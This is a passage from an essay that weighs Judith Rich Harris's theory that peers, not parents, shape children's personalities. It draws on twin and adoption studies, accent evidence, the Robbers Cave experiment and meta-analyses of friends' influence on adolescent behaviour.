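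Most of this was already in the 1995 article, which listed four tendencies that humans share with other primates: attachment to a group, hostility to strangers, competition for status and the capacity for close bonds with individuals. The revision mainly adds an account of how status shapes personality. As Mullen's review of *No Two Alike* argues, the theory doesn't depend on Harris's view that the systems are separate devices that evolved for separate purposes. A child could average over a category and keep track of her rank even if one general-purpose learning process did both.

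### Why childhood comes first

Harris places most socialization before adolescence, though popular accounts often treat her theory as one about teenagers and peer pressure. In her account, socialization starts in nursery school or day care, speeds up in the single-sex groups of primary school and levels off in adolescence. Preschoolers already make faces behind the teacher's back. Researchers found that the best way to get a preschooler to eat a food she dislikes is to seat her with children who like it, which works better than anything her parents say. By the first or second grade, a child of immigrants speaks the local language competently.

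Adolescents sort themselves into crowds such as jocks and brains, and most of the similarity among a crowd's members existed before the crowd formed. Harris therefore doesn't expect adolescent friends to account for much of an adult's personality. On her account, the main change in adolescence is that being a boy or a girl matters less than it did, while being a teenager rather than an adult matters more.

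She also dismisses the kind of evidence behind the familiar conformity curve from Berndt's dilemmas. An adult asks the questions, which may bring out a child's home habits, and what children say they would do is a poor guide to what they do. She thinks children who have to choose between their parents' wishes and their friends' are really answering a question about whom they love more. These are fair complaints, but they apply as much to the low peer scores in childhood as to the high ones in adolescence. If the curve is worthless, it can't show whether peers matter more or less to a 9-year-old than to a 14-year-old.

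A Swedish study that followed shy and bold toddlers from 18 months to 16 years gives limited evidence about the timing. Their temperaments changed little before the age of 6, but between 6 and 16 the bold children of both sexes calmed down and the shy boys, though not the shy girls, became less fearful. Harris argues that other boys tease a timid boy until he learns to hide his distress, while girls don't mind a timid girl. The researchers attributed the change to shared ideas of how boys and girls should behave, and left open who enforces them. Pressure from fathers who want tough sons could have much the same effect, and the study doesn't show whether the change came in primary school or adolescence.

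The status system is a partial exception to this early timing. As Mullen describes the 2006 book, children have some idea of their rank by age 6 or 7, but their status in adolescence determines how they come to see themselves. So a girl might have learned how to behave like a girl by 10 and still be finding out at 15 how she compares with the others.

### Socialization without approval

In Harris's theory, a child can take on the norms of a group that doesn't like her, whereas popular accounts tend to assume that children conform because they want to be liked. Harris wrote that the group is a social category whose members need not meet, and that a child can identify with it even if they reject her. She later told Workman that the term "peer group" was misleading because it made people think of friends. She said the socialization system "computes means". A girl who watches other girls from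 a distance can work out how girls behave without ever speaking to one.

An experiment by the social psychologist Henri Tajfel shows that people can favour their own group without knowing who else is in it. He told schoolboys that they were either overestimators or underestimators, supposedly based on their guesses at the number of dots on a screen. The boys gave more money to members of their own group than to the other group, though they had nothing to gain themselves. It is hard to see whose approval they could have been after, except perhaps the experimenter's. The experiment doesn't show whether people also take on their group's habits, because these groups had none.

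Approval, then, belongs mostly to the relationship system, which deals with what a particular person feels about the child, and the status system, which deals with what people in general think of her. Harris doesn't divide it up this way, but her descriptions suggest it. In the social pull formula, the approval weight w covers what these two systems respond to. The socialization system would need a separate term, perhaps for how common an act is among people like oneself. That term could be large even for a girl whose n is close to zero because she has no friends.

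The Swedish results on the Moral Dilemmas Test fit this rather well, since the children's shift towards their peers didn't seem to depend on an audience. The London experiments on risk fit less well. Young adolescents followed teenagers only slightly more than adults, if at all, even though an anonymous teenager is an almost pure example of a social category. That doesn't seriously weaken the theory, since changing a rating once is very different from acquiring a habit.

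In some of Harris's own examples, children conform to avoid their peers' disapproval. In the 1995 article, an 11-year-old girl explains that if she chose to sit next to a boy, the others would scorn her and tease her for months. A psycholinguist recalls how boys from other parts of the country mocked his Chicago accent at a Boy Scout gathering, and how hard he practised to get rid of it. The theory can allow for this, as long as most children would pick up most of the norms even without wanting to avoid disapproval. To test that, researchers would need to compare children who are equally familiar with a group's habits but differ in how much they want its approval.

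### Accents and languages

Harris relies heavily on speech as evidence, for two good reasons she gave to Workman. Anyone can hear whether a person has a foreign accent. Genes also don't determine whether a person speaks Swahili or Japanese, so if a child's speech resembles her parents', she must have learned it from someone.

Children of immigrants usually grow up with the accent of the other children in the neighbourhood, even when they speak their parents' language at home. Harris adds that the children must meet their peers' language before puberty, and that their parents' language must be rare in the area. Where many families share a language, the children may keep it, or keep a foreign accent, because their peers speak that way too. This exception supports the theory because the children's speech changes with their peers, although the adults they hear also differ in these areas.

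A child's change of accent is better evidence than her change of language. To play with the neighbours, she needs a language they understand, but a slight foreign accent rarely stops anyone from understanding her, and she loses it anyway. However, she may just be copying the speech she hears most. Peers would still be the source of her new accent, but she would not need to place herself in a category to acquire it.

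Baron-Cohen and Staunton studied autistic children and young adults whose immigrant mothers spoke English with a foreign accent. They found that 83% had kept their mother's accent, while their non-autistic brothers and sisters had not, and concluded that the autistic children lacked the usual drive to identify with peers. Comparing siblings controls for the home but not for time spent with peers. Autistic children who talk less with other children also hear less of those children's accent, which could help explain the result.

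In the late 1800s, sugar plantations in Hawaii brought in workers from many countries who had no language in common. They got by with a pidgin, a rudimentary language without articles, prepositions or a fixed word order. Between 1900 and 1920 their children developed a full language, a creole. The linguist Derek Bickerton later interviewed people who had grown up there and found no trace of their parents' national origins in their speech. The parents had tried hard to keep their ancestral languages alive. The children could not have learned the creole from other adults in the neighbourhood either, because the adults spoke pidgin to each other.

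This is strong evidence that children can get a language from each other, but weaker evidence for the exact course of events, because Bickerton reconstructed those events decades later from the speech of middle-aged and older people. His method assumes that each age group still spoke the version it had spoken in childhood, which is close to what Harris wants to prove.

One objection is that immigrants' children drop the home language because it has low prestige. Harris responds with the example of deaf children of hearing parents, at a time when schools tried to suppress sign language. A few pupils with deaf parents brought signing into the dormitories, where the others learned it from them and used it in secret. It became their native language despite their teachers' efforts. Prestige can't explain this, but convenience can, because signing was the only available language that a deaf child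 could fully perceive. Harris also notes that children who start signing in middle childhood never become as proficient as those who see it from infancy, so early experience at home still affects how well a child learns a language.

Harris also mentions that hearing children of deaf parents grow up speaking like their peers. This shows that a child can learn to speak without parents who speak to her, but not whether she would prefer her parents' speech or her peers' if she could hear both.

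Speech may also be a special case. Adults who learn a new language almost always keep an accent, which suggests that the brain becomes worse at learning sounds with age, whatever group a person belongs to. So accents could settle in childhood for reasons that don't apply to honesty or diligence. Harris accepts that children may learn language in a specialized way, but argues that the motive for choosing one accent over another is general. This is plausible, but establishing it would require evidence from behavior other than accents.

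### Nannies and boarding schools

Upper-class British boys of the early 1900s spent their first eight years mainly with nannies and governesses and the next ten at boarding school. One man who had been at Eton said that fathers contributed mostly a lecture each holiday on fortitude, fitness and trying hard at games. Yet the boys turned out much like their fathers, with the same accent. Harris attributes this to the schools, which the fathers had also attended and where older boys had passed customs down to younger ones for generations.

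This is the least convincing of her examples. The source on the boys' upbringing is a memoir, and nobody compared these boys with similar boys who stayed at home. Sons inherit their fathers' genes, which may explain some of the likeness in character, and they often inherit money and prospects too. Genes can't explain the accent, but the boys also heard it from schoolmasters, and from their mothers and visitors during the holidays. The example does show that a son can resemble a father he hardly sees, so a resemblance between parent and child doesn't prove that the parent produced it.

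### The Robbers Cave experiment

Children usually choose friends who are like them, so it is hard to tell how a group has changed its members. Harris therefore gives great importance to an experiment at the Robbers Cave summer camp, which Muzafer Sherif and colleagues described in a 1961 book. They selected 22 boys, all about 11 years old and as alike as possible, and split them arbitrarily into two groups. Any later difference between the groups could not have come from boys picking similar friends.

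The groups called themselves the Rattlers and the Eagles. Even before they met, the Rattlers wanted to chase off the boys they could hear playing in the distance. The groups soon developed different norms. The Rattlers prided themselves on being tough and didn't cry over small injuries, while the Eagles allowed crying. The Eagles decided to stop swearing after they noticed how much the Rattlers swore. Boys also took on roles within their groups. One Rattler became the clown, and another earned the name "Nudie" for being the first to swim naked.

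The camp produced assimilation, contrast and differentiation. The decision about swearing is the best evidence for contrast, because the boys gave the other group's behaviour as their reason. The Rattlers' toughness is harder to interpret, since there were only two groups and any two will differ in some way, perhaps because of one or two forceful members. The experimenters also wrote the account of the camp.

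More importantly, the experiment can't test the boldest part of the theory, because there were no parents at the camp and the boys weren't followed after the summer. It shows that boys of 11 can take on new norms quickly in a new group, but not that the norms last; the Rattlers may well have cried over minor injuries once they were home.

Thomas Kindermann's study of fourth- and fifth-grade classrooms comes closer to ordinary life. During the school year many children moved from one clique to another, and their attitude to schoolwork tended to shift towards that of the new clique. Harris points out that a child's intelligence and her parents' attitudes are unlikely to change much in a few months, so they probably don't explain the shift. But a girl may look for friends who have lost interest in school because she is already losing interest herself.

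### Status and roles

The idea that rank and role within the group shape personality has the least evidence. Harris admitted in 2000 that it was "still largely untested", and that she had only anecdotes for the effect of roles and nicknames. Many studies had found that children rejected by their peers have more problems later. The rejection may have caused the problems, or the other children may have noticed early signs of them. The usual questionnaires also measure how well liked a child is, not how much power she has. A bully can be disliked but powerful, and think well of himself.

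Harris said a proper test would require researchers to follow children in their groups for years, record each child's rank and role, and include twins or other relatives to separate the effects of status from those of genes. As of 2000, nobody had done this.

Harris looked for something that affects a boy's status but doesn't directly affect his personality, and settled on height. Small boys tend to rank low among their peers. A 1957 study found that boys who matured late ended up nearly as tall as those who matured early, but their adult personalities differed. The early maturers were more dominant, relaxed and poised, while the late maturers were more impulsive and touchy. Harris called it the best study on the question and said it badly needed repeating. However, early and late maturers also differ in when puberty's hormones reach them, and that could affect personality regardless of how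 other boys treat them.

By 2006 Harris had another piece of evidence, from economists who studied why tall men earn more. According to Farnam Street's description of the study, the extra pay depended on a man's height as an adolescent. Men who grew late and ended up tall earned no extra. Harris would predict this if tall teenagers gain status and keep the confidence that comes with it. The study is a test of sorts, since the result could easily have gone the other way. But the economists measured pay, not personality, and being tall at 16 may go with good health, a comfortable home or a place in the school team. The study also doesn't cover nicknames, roles or girls.

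Identical twins remain the hardest case, because they start with the same genes and usually grow up to be nearly the same height. Harris expects their classmates to treat them differently anyway, and small differences in rank to grow. A critical Econlib post on *No Two Alike* calls this part of the theory poorly fleshed out. It also says Harris probably overstates how different such twins are, since even the same person gets somewhat different scores when taking a personality test twice. Some of the differences the status system is supposed to explain may therefore be measurement error.

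## How much parents shape their children

Many of Harris's critics accept the twin and adoption results behind her theory but dispute her conclusion that parents have no lasting effect on personality.

### The twin method

Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that differ between people. Both kinds usually grow up in one home at the same time. Researchers measure a trait in many pairs, see how strongly twins of each kind resemble each other, and use the gap to divide the differences among people into three shares. A is the share due to additive genetic effects, in which many genes each add or subtract a little. C is the share due to the shared environment, meaning whatever non-genetic influences make children raised in the same family alike. E is the share due to the nonshared environment, which covers everything non-genetic that makes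 children of the same family differ, including chance and measurement error. Then

identical-twin correlation = A + C

fraternal-twin correlation = A/2 + C

and E is the rest, 1 − A − C. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves A/2, so

A = 2 × (identical-twin correlation − fraternal-twin correlation)

C = 2 × fraternal-twin correlation − identical-twin correlation

*Temperament and Character in the Child and Adolescent Twin Study in Sweden* reports that cooperativeness scores correlated at 0.59 in 423 identical pairs and at 0.40 in 408 fraternal pairs. This gives A = 2 × 0.19 = 0.38, C = 0.80 − 0.59 = 0.21, and E = 0.41. About a fifth of the variation in these young people's cooperativeness was associated with the family they grew up in. The estimate is rough, since the 95% confidence interval for C runs from 0.04 to 0.37.

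The formulas can fail, as they do for persistence in the same twins. The correlations were 0.56 for identical twins and 0.11 for fraternal twins, which gives an A of 0.90 and a C of −0.34, but a share can't be negative. The likely cause is non-additive genetic effects, in which one gene's effect depends on which others are present. Identical twins share every combination of genes, but fraternal twins share only about a quarter of two-gene combinations, so they can be less than half as alike as identical twins.

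Non-additive effects can also hide a real effect of the shared environment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that additive effects account for 0.20 of the differences in a trait, interactions between pairs of genes for 0.30 and the shared environment for 0.10. Identical twins would correlate at 0.60, and fraternal twins at 0.10 + 0.075 + 0.10 = 0.275. The formula gives a C of −0.05, and a researcher would probably report that the home made no difference.

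### Assumptions and adoption studies

The twin method also assumes that both kinds of twins have equally similar environments. If parents treat identical twins more alike just because they know the twins are identical, A comes out too high and C too low. But as Steven Byrnes explains in *Heritability*, the assumption allows for some differences in treatment. Two identical boys may both be stubborn for genetic reasons, and their parents may be strict with both as a result. Any lasting effect of that strictness correctly counts as genetic, because the boys' genes led to it.

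Researchers can check the assumption by studying twins whose parents were wrong about whether they were identical or fraternal. Eric Turkheimer, a behaviour geneticist whom Byrnes quotes at length, thinks these checks generally support the assumption, but not well enough to justify arguing over the second decimal place.

Other errors raise or lower C. When people marry partners who resemble them, fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genes, which makes C too high. Genes may also have different effects in different homes. *Personality Genomics* (Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an inherited taste for thrills that leads to more antisocial behaviour in permissive homes. The twin formulas count this interaction as genetic.

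Adoption studies help because unrelated children who grow up together share a home but no family genes. The correlation between them therefore estimates C directly, and non-additive genetic effects can't lower that estimate. Identical twins who grow up apart provide the opposite comparison, with the same genes and different homes.

Adoption studies have their own problems, though. Agencies tend to place the babies of better-off mothers with richer families. Some children spend months with their biological mothers before they are adopted. People who adopt are seldom very poor, so adoptive homes differ from each other less than homes in general do.

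### How large the shared environment is

*Fifty Years of Twin Studies* (Polderman, Benyamin and colleagues, 2015) pooled virtually every twin study published between 1958 and 2012, from 2,748 publications. The table below applies the formulas to some of its average correlations.

| Group of traits | Identical twins | Fraternal twins | A | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperament and personality | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.48 | −0.01 | 0.53 |
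| Depressive episodes | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Conduct disorders | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Higher-level cognition | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Height | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Social values | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.51 |

For personality, C is zero or negligible. The row for height shows why C should not be read as a measure of parenting. Parents can't make a child taller by pressing them to grow, and although good food may raise the figure, tall people marrying each other would also raise it.

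Averaged over all traits, the original studies reported a C of 0.17, while the formulas give 0.04. The gap is largely due to how researchers choose their models. When C looks negative, they usually replace it with non-additive genetic effects in the model. Polderman and colleagues then recorded C as zero, so the average included positive errors without the negative ones that would have offset them.

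The personality figures combine children and adults, but C is probably not large in adults alone, because estimates of C across all traits were lower after adolescence. C can be much higher early in life. *Heritability of Psychological Traits and Developmental Milestones in Infancy* reports a C of 0.59 for language. A bigger limitation is that less than 6% of the studies came from Asia, Africa and South America combined.

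More recent studies also find little sign that growing up in the same family makes people's personalities more alike. Schwaba and colleagues describe shared environmental effects on personality as typically absent. In *Familial Similarity and Heritability of Personality Traits and Life Satisfaction Are Higher*, Mõttus, Kandler and colleagues (2025) supplemented the usual self-reports with ratings by people who knew the participants. They found no evidence that shared family experience made relatives more alike, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Inherited traits can be overstated, study shows*. PsyPost's *Narcissism runs in the family but not because of parenting* describes a family study that likewise found no sign that parents pass on narcissism through how they raise their children.

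Researchers agree less about how much genes matter. *Heritability of personality* (Vukasović and Bratko, 2015), a meta-analysis, puts the genetic share of personality differences at 0.47 in twin studies but 0.22 in family and adoption studies. Non-additive genetic effects may explain the gap, since they make identical twins especially alike. In *Missing Heritability Revisited*, Turkheimer considers twin estimates almost certainly inflated, but he doesn't attribute the excess to parents. He suggests that anyone who thinks parents' personalities shape their children's should look for a correlation between the two in adoptive families.

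### Harris's conclusion and her critics

In *Children Don't Do Things Half Way*, a 1999 interview, Harris said that how parents rear a child has no long-term effects on its personality, intelligence or mental health. She reasoned that if being reared by conscientious parents made children more conscientious, two children from the same conscientious home should both end up above average. Children from the same home would then resemble each other in conscientiousness more than their genes predict, but they don't.

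She called this a null hypothesis, a starting assumption of no effect that others should have to disprove, and admitted that she couldn't prove it. In a typical study, the shared environment accounts for about 5% of the variation in adult personality. Harris attributed that 5% to what siblings share outside the home, but no available method could show whether she was right. She also conceded that researchers might have overlooked subtle effects, that parents might affect their children in unpredictable ways, and that a bad enough home might do permanent damage.

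Collins, Maccoby and colleagues, in *Contemporary Research on Parenting* (2000), and the psychologist Deborah Vandell (2000) defended the view that parents influence their children. They cited experiments in which researchers try to change children by training their parents, and evidence that the same upbringing affects different children differently. They also argued that parents influence children's lives outside the home by choosing their neighbourhood and school.

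Much of the older evidence was weaker than this, and Harris's complaints about it are mostly fair. Her 2000 reply to Vandell describes a study in which parents and adolescents each reported on the parents' negative behaviour and the adolescents' antisocial behaviour. Each person's two reports correlated with each other, but one person's report of the parenting barely correlated with another's report of the adolescent. Following children over time doesn't settle whether parenting caused a change, because genes can cause change too. A boy who is blond at 5 may be brown-haired at 25 and bald at 75, whatever his parents do.

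### Training the parents

Random assignment deals with this problem, since chance alone determines which families get the training. In Harris's theory, children learn how to behave at home and at school separately, so training their parents should improve their behaviour at home but not at school.

Most of the trials she reviewed couldn't test this. Some had no control group, some relied on parents' reports, and some trained the teachers as well. She singled out a 1999 trial by Forgatch and DeGarmo that avoided these faults. The training took place only at home, and the teachers who rated the children didn't know which families had received it. Their ratings showed no difference between the two groups.

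Forgatch and DeGarmo nevertheless reported that children did better at school when their parents' methods had improved. As Harris objected, this comparison gives up the advantage of random assignment. Parents who respond well to training may be calmer or better organized to begin with, and may have passed these traits on to their children genetically.

Wierson and Forehand, who had spent years training parents, reached a similar conclusion in 1994. They wrote that the training improved behaviour at home but that nobody had shown that it did so at school. These results support Harris's claim that learning stays tied to its setting more strongly than they support her claim that parenting has no lasting effect. A trial that measures behaviour at school soon after the training may miss effects that appear years later, and a small trial may miss modest effects. The trials also confirm that parents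 can change how a child behaves at home, which Harris never denied.

Two studies of spanking in the same issue of a medical journal fit her view that setting matters. In one, mothers reported that children who were often spanked became more aggressive. In the other, spanked children did not, on the whole, report getting into more fights at school. This could mean that spanking affects children's behavior only at home. But the mothers and children answered different questions, which could also explain the difference, and neither study was an experiment.

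### Different effects on different children

In principle, parents could have large effects on personality even with a C of zero. Suppose strict parents make bold children calmer and timid children more anxious, by equal amounts. The average effect of strictness is then zero, and two unrelated children from a strict home need not end up alike, even though their parents have changed both of them. The twin formulas would count these changes as genetic, because identical twins share both the temperament and the home.

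Harris replied that such an interaction can't explain why identical twins from the same home differ, since they have the same genes. That is true, but parents could still matter through interactions. Her evidence from twins raised apart is more useful. If strictness had opposite effects on bold and timid children, two bold twins raised in different homes should often turn out differently. But growing up together doesn't make identical twins noticeably more alike than growing up apart.

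She also cites an adoption study in which Plomin, DeFries and Fulker looked for interactions in hundreds of analyses and found about as many as chance would produce. Some interactions do recur across studies. Children with an inherited risk of crime, alcoholism or schizophrenia are more likely to develop the problem if they grow up in bad circumstances. But bad homes tend to be in bad neighbourhoods, and these studies can't show which does the harm.

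Parents also treat their own children differently, but in a study by David Reiss and colleagues, they were mostly responding to differences that already existed rather than creating them. The researchers followed 720 pairs of adolescent siblings, including twins, half-siblings and stepsiblings, for three years and combined reports from parents, adolescents and observers. Harris reports that genes accounted for virtually all the correlations between parents' behaviour and how the adolescents turned out. The families were overwhelmingly White and middle-class, which limits how far the result extends.

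Recent studies of differences between identical twins are less uniform. In *Maternal expressions of warmth and negativity and adolescent mental health* (2025), the twin who received more warmth from the mother at 10 had slightly fewer behaviour problems at 18. The standardized effect was −0.11, so differences in warmth accounted statistically for about 1% of the variation in behaviour differences between twins. *Less Positive Parenting Appears to be a Consequence, Rather Than a Cause* (2026) found no such link between childhood parenting and later antisocial behaviour. In fraternal pairs, the twin who had behaved worse as a child later received less positive parenting. If warmth itself does affect behaviour, its effect on differences between twins seems to be small.

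### Caplan's objection

Harris largely agreed with her critics that neighbourhoods matter. She cited a study in which African American children from poor neighbourhoods were more aggressive than White children, while those from mostly White, middle-class neighbourhoods were not significantly more aggressive. She also cited David Rowe's findings on delinquency, which the shared environment does affect in adolescence. Siblings were more likely to be both delinquent or both law-abiding if they were close in age and spent a lot of time together. Harris took this as a sign that they shared friends.

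This creates a problem for Harris's own theory. The economist Bryan Caplan agrees with her that upbringing has little effect on how adults turn out, but he stresses this problem in *Harris' Major Malfunction*. Where a family lives largely determines which other children live nearby and go to the same school. If those peers shaped adult personality, children from the same family would resemble each other, and C would be large.

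Caplan illustrates this with Bruce Sacerdote's study of Korean orphans whom an agency had assigned at random to American families. Some grew up in rich neighbourhoods with good schools, others in families only modestly above the poverty line. Their adult outcomes depended little on their adoptive family's income. The children in richer homes also had richer classmates, so their classmates' wealth apparently didn't matter much either.

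How much Caplan's objection rules out depends on how similar siblings' relevant experiences with peers are. As a rough calculation, suppose peers explain 30% of the differences in adult personality, and these experiences correlate at 0.5 between siblings. Peers alone would then raise C to 0.15, three times Harris's figure. If the correlation were only 0.1, they would raise it to 0.03, which is consistent with the data.

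The strength of the objection therefore depends on which peer experiences matter. It is strong against the idea that children's personalities differ lastingly because their neighbourhoods or schools have different norms, since siblings usually grow up with the same norms and twins often have the same group of friends. It is much weaker against Harris's idea that rank and role within the group shape personality, because two sisters with the same school and friends can still have different roles, such as leader and clown.

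Caplan's argument also misses some peer effects because they count as genetic, as he acknowledges. If a girl with a gift for mathematics finds friends like herself, their effect on her counts under A. Norms that everybody in a study shares create no differences between people, so they don't show up in C. The Korean adoptees, for example, all learned English, whatever their parents earned. A commenter on Caplan's post adds that he has partly just relabelled peer effects as family effects, and that the useful question is how much peers matter for a given family. Still, the usual account, which simply transfers about half the credit for personality from parents to peers, doesn't work.

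### The rest of the variation

If neither the home nor the neighbourhood explains much, the non-genetic half of the variation must come from things siblings don't share. In 2000, Turkheimer and Mary Waldron pooled studies that had tried to identify them. Researchers in those studies had measured differences in how parents treated siblings, in siblings' relationships with each other, and in their friends and teachers, along with birth order and age gaps. According to Byrnes's summary, no factor had an effect statistically distinguishable from zero. Turkheimer has used the term "gloomy prospect" for the possibility that no systematic explanation exists.

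Harris cited this meta-analysis with approval because it supported her claim that psychologists hadn't found the important influences. But the measured influences included differences between siblings' friendships, so the results counted against peer influence as well as parental influence. She could reply that the studies rarely measured rank within a group, which is what matters in her theory. That reply would leave her theory possible but wouldn't be evidence for it.

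Part of E may not come from the environment. Some of it is measurement error, because people answer personality questions differently on different days. *Genetics of biologically based psychological differences* also includes in E mutations that arise during life and random changes in how genes work. When Mõttus and colleagues combined self-reports with other people's ratings, genes accounted for about two-thirds of the differences in personality, leaving about a third for E instead of half. Much of the apparent effect of experience was therefore probably noise in the questionnaires.

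E also includes luck, which can create differences that no survey of friendship quality would detect. For example, one twin's friend may introduce her to her future husband, while the other twin's equally pleasant friend doesn't know anyone suitable.

### Where parents leave a mark

Parents have more lasting effects on outcomes other than personality. In the table, social values have a C of about a third, and Polderman and colleagues also found patterns suggesting that shared environment substantially affects religion and education.

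Byrnes cites a 1990 study in which religious affiliation depended strongly on the shared environment. A 2012 study found the same for the political party Americans identify with, but not for how liberal or conservative they are overall. He thinks people pick up a default label in childhood and often keep it, then find a place within that church or party that suits their temperament. He suspects that local friends influence party labels more than parents do, so even a large shared-environment effect wouldn't show which of them was responsible.

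Some political attitudes do seem to come partly from parents. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, a 2025 study of twins and their families, reports that parents pass on right-wing authoritarianism (roughly, a preference for obedience and convention) through the environment as well as through genes. Environmental transmission from parents was negligible for social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups ranking above others.

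Education is perhaps the clearest case, because teenagers usually decide about college while they still live with their parents, who may also be paying. Byrnes cites a 2020 adoption study that found that the shared environment strongly affects college attainment. Evidence from DNA supports this. Researchers can score each person by adding up the tiny associations between many genetic variants and years of schooling. In one very large study, that score accounted for 13% of the differences in education between unrelated people, but only 3% after the researchers adjusted for the parents' DNA. For height, the same adjustment lowered the figure only from 34% to 28%.

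Genes that parents have but don't pass on still predict their child's schooling. Since the child doesn't carry these genes, they may help indirectly, by making the parents richer or more bookish. Some of the correlation could reflect differences between social or ethnic groups rather than anything parents do.

Parents can also make children more likely to choose something unusual by introducing them to it. Byrnes gives the example of Churubusco, a tiny town in Indiana. Hardly any American adults live there, but people who grew up there are far more likely to than anyone else, because they know the town exists and what living there is like. The same applies to taking up needlework or an obscure trade. It doesn't apply to shyness or dishonesty, which most people discover without being introduced to them.

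Twin and adoption studies contain few families with severe neglect, so we can't infer from a low C among ordinary homes what happens to a child who is starved or left alone for days. Byrnes considers lifelong effects well established for childhood malnutrition and quite likely for extreme abuse and neglect. He also notes that adoption from a very poor country into a rich one raises adult IQ, even though differences among homes within rich countries have little lasting effect on it. Harris makes a similar exception for very bad homes.

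### Small shares and useful help

C describes how much existing differences between families contribute to existing differences between people. Changing a child's circumstances could still have a large effect even if C is small. Parents deciding whether to do something need to know how much it would change their child.

Even 5% is larger than it sounds. The typical size of a family's effect is the square root of its share of the variance, so 5% gives √0.05, or about 0.22 standard deviations. If one home is better than average by that amount and another is worse by the same amount, their children would differ by about 0.45 standard deviations on average, close to a medium effect. But the 5% covers everything siblings share, including the neighbourhood and the school, so a single decision, such as whether to pay for violin lessons, would normally account for much less.

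A rare influence can have a large effect on the people it reaches but explain almost none of the variance. Suppose one child in 100 receives help that improves a trait by one standard deviation. The help accounts for about 0.01 × 0.99 × 1², or 1%, of the original variance, which would be hard to detect in a twin study. Byrnes mentions David Burns, a therapist who claims he can often cure stubborn depression in a single two-hour conversation. Having Burns as a father might protect a child against depression, but he has had too few children for twin studies to show whether it does.

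Something that every family does adds nothing to C either, however much it matters. The same is true of changes that affect a whole generation. In Lehrer's 2009 interview *Do Parents Matter?*, Harris tried to get around this by comparing generations. American parents had come to hit their children less and praise them more, yet in her view adults were no less aggressive and no happier than their grandparents had been. This is the right kind of comparison, but it is weak evidence because so much else changed over those 70 years.

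Parents have reasons to be kind even if kindness has no lasting effects. Childhood is a good part of a life, and a parent who stops shouting improves the child's life immediately. Byrnes makes this point, and he also thinks people greatly overestimate how much ordinary parenting shapes adults. Both views are consistent with the twin data.

### Adult traits and adolescent approval

We can learn much less from the data about whose approval a 14-year-old wants. A 40-year-old woman's personality may show no trace of how strict her parents were, even if she spent her first ten years trying to please them and the next ten trying to please her friends. A C of zero for adult personality is consistent with that history, but equally consistent with one in which her mother's opinion always mattered more to her than her friends' did. Families do have lasting effects on religious affiliation, but those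 effects don't show whose approval matters more either, since a girl may keep going to church because her parents would be upset if she stopped or because her friends go too.

Byrnes thinks toddlers admire their parents and admire somewhat older children at least as much. As they grow up, he says, they admire their friends more and their parents less, typically to the point that, during puberty, they dislike what their parents like. In the social pull formula, the parents' w would fall and eventually turn negative. This is part of his general account of how children learn from others, and the twin correlations for adult personality could be exactly the same if he were wrong about this shift.

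## How friends' approval changes behaviour

Comparing adolescents with their friends is more direct than studying twins, and it shows that friends tend to behave alike. Teenagers who drink, for example, tend to have friends who drink. They may have chosen friends who already drank, which is selection, or the friends may have changed each other, which is influence. They may also all drink because a local shop sells alcohol to teenagers. Even if friends do change each other, the reason may not be a wish for approval.

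### Separating selection from influence

One method is to survey adolescents and their friends, then survey the adolescents again months later. Suppose two girls drink equally often in September, but one has friends who drink more. If she drinks more than the other girl by June, her friends may have influenced her. Researchers can make this comparison for a whole sample with three correlations:

influence estimate = (later likeness − starting likeness × stability) ÷ (1 − starting likeness²)

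Starting likeness is the correlation between the friends' behaviour and the adolescent's in the first survey. Later likeness is the correlation between the friends' behaviour in the first survey and the adolescent's in the second. Stability is the correlation between the adolescent's behaviour in the first survey and in the second.

Giletta and colleagues (2021) applied this formula to 60 studies of 47,423 young people, who were 12.5 years old on average at the start. The behaviours included drinking, aggression, depression and homework. The average correlations were about 0.308 for starting likeness, 0.254 for later likeness and 0.582 for stability. Without any influence, we'd expect a later likeness of 0.308 × 0.582 = 0.179, because friends start out alike and habits partly persist. The actual figure is 0.075 higher, and dividing that by 0.905 gives an estimated influence of 0.08. So if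 two girls drink the same amount at first, but one's friends drink a standard deviation more than the other's, she should later drink only 0.08 standard deviations more. The estimate didn't vary reliably with age or type of behaviour, but it was larger when the surveys were closer together.

*Distorted meta-analytic findings on peer influence* (Sorjonen, Nilsonne and Melin, 2023) argues that even this small effect may not be real. Suppose both girls reported drinking twice a month in September. Since friends tend to drink alike, the girl with heavy-drinking friends is more likely to have reported too little, and the other girl too much. By June their reports are probably more accurate, so the first girl seems to have increased her drinking relative to the second, even if neither has changed. In a simulation where friends had no influence, the formula still gave an effect of 0.13, which is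 larger than the effect in the real data.

Sorjonen and colleagues reanalysed 58 of the studies with two further calculations, which should come out differently depending on whether the influence is real.

| What friends' starting behaviour predicts | If influence is real | If it is only error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later behaviour, among adolescents who started alike | Positive | Positive | 0.08 |
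| Starting behaviour, among adolescents who ended alike | Negative | Positive | 0.17 |
| Change between the two surveys | Positive | Near zero or negative | −0.06 |

Both new results point to error, so the 0.08 is poor evidence that influence exists, let alone of its size. Sorjonen and colleagues make clear that the results don't rule out influence. For instance, friends who had already made each other alike before the first survey would have little left to change.

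Network models use more information, because every pupil in a class or year reports her own behaviour and names her friends at least twice. Suppose the older sister and a girl with blue hair aren't friends in September, but by March they are friends and both have blue hair. This could be influence if they became friends before the sister dyed her hair, or selection if they became friends afterwards. Because nobody recorded the order, the model treats the months in between as a series of small steps. In each step, one pupil makes or drops a friendship or changes her behaviour slightly. The model then estimates which tendencies in friendship and behaviour best explain the changes across the whole network.

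Ivaniushina and Titkova (2021), in *Peer influence in adolescent drinking behavior*, pooled 26 articles that used network models. They found both selection (teenagers befriended those who drank as they did) and influence (teenagers' drinking moved towards their friends'). The effect size for influence (d) was between 0.25 and 0.70, depending on how the model defined it. In one version, each additional friend who drank more than the teenager did raised the odds that she would drink more by 13%. The odds of befriending someone with the same drinking score were also 13% higher. This evidence may be weaker than it looks, because Sorjonen and colleagues still got an influence effect when they ran a network model on data simulated without any influence, though they call that result preliminary.

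### Roommates, assigned groups and experiments

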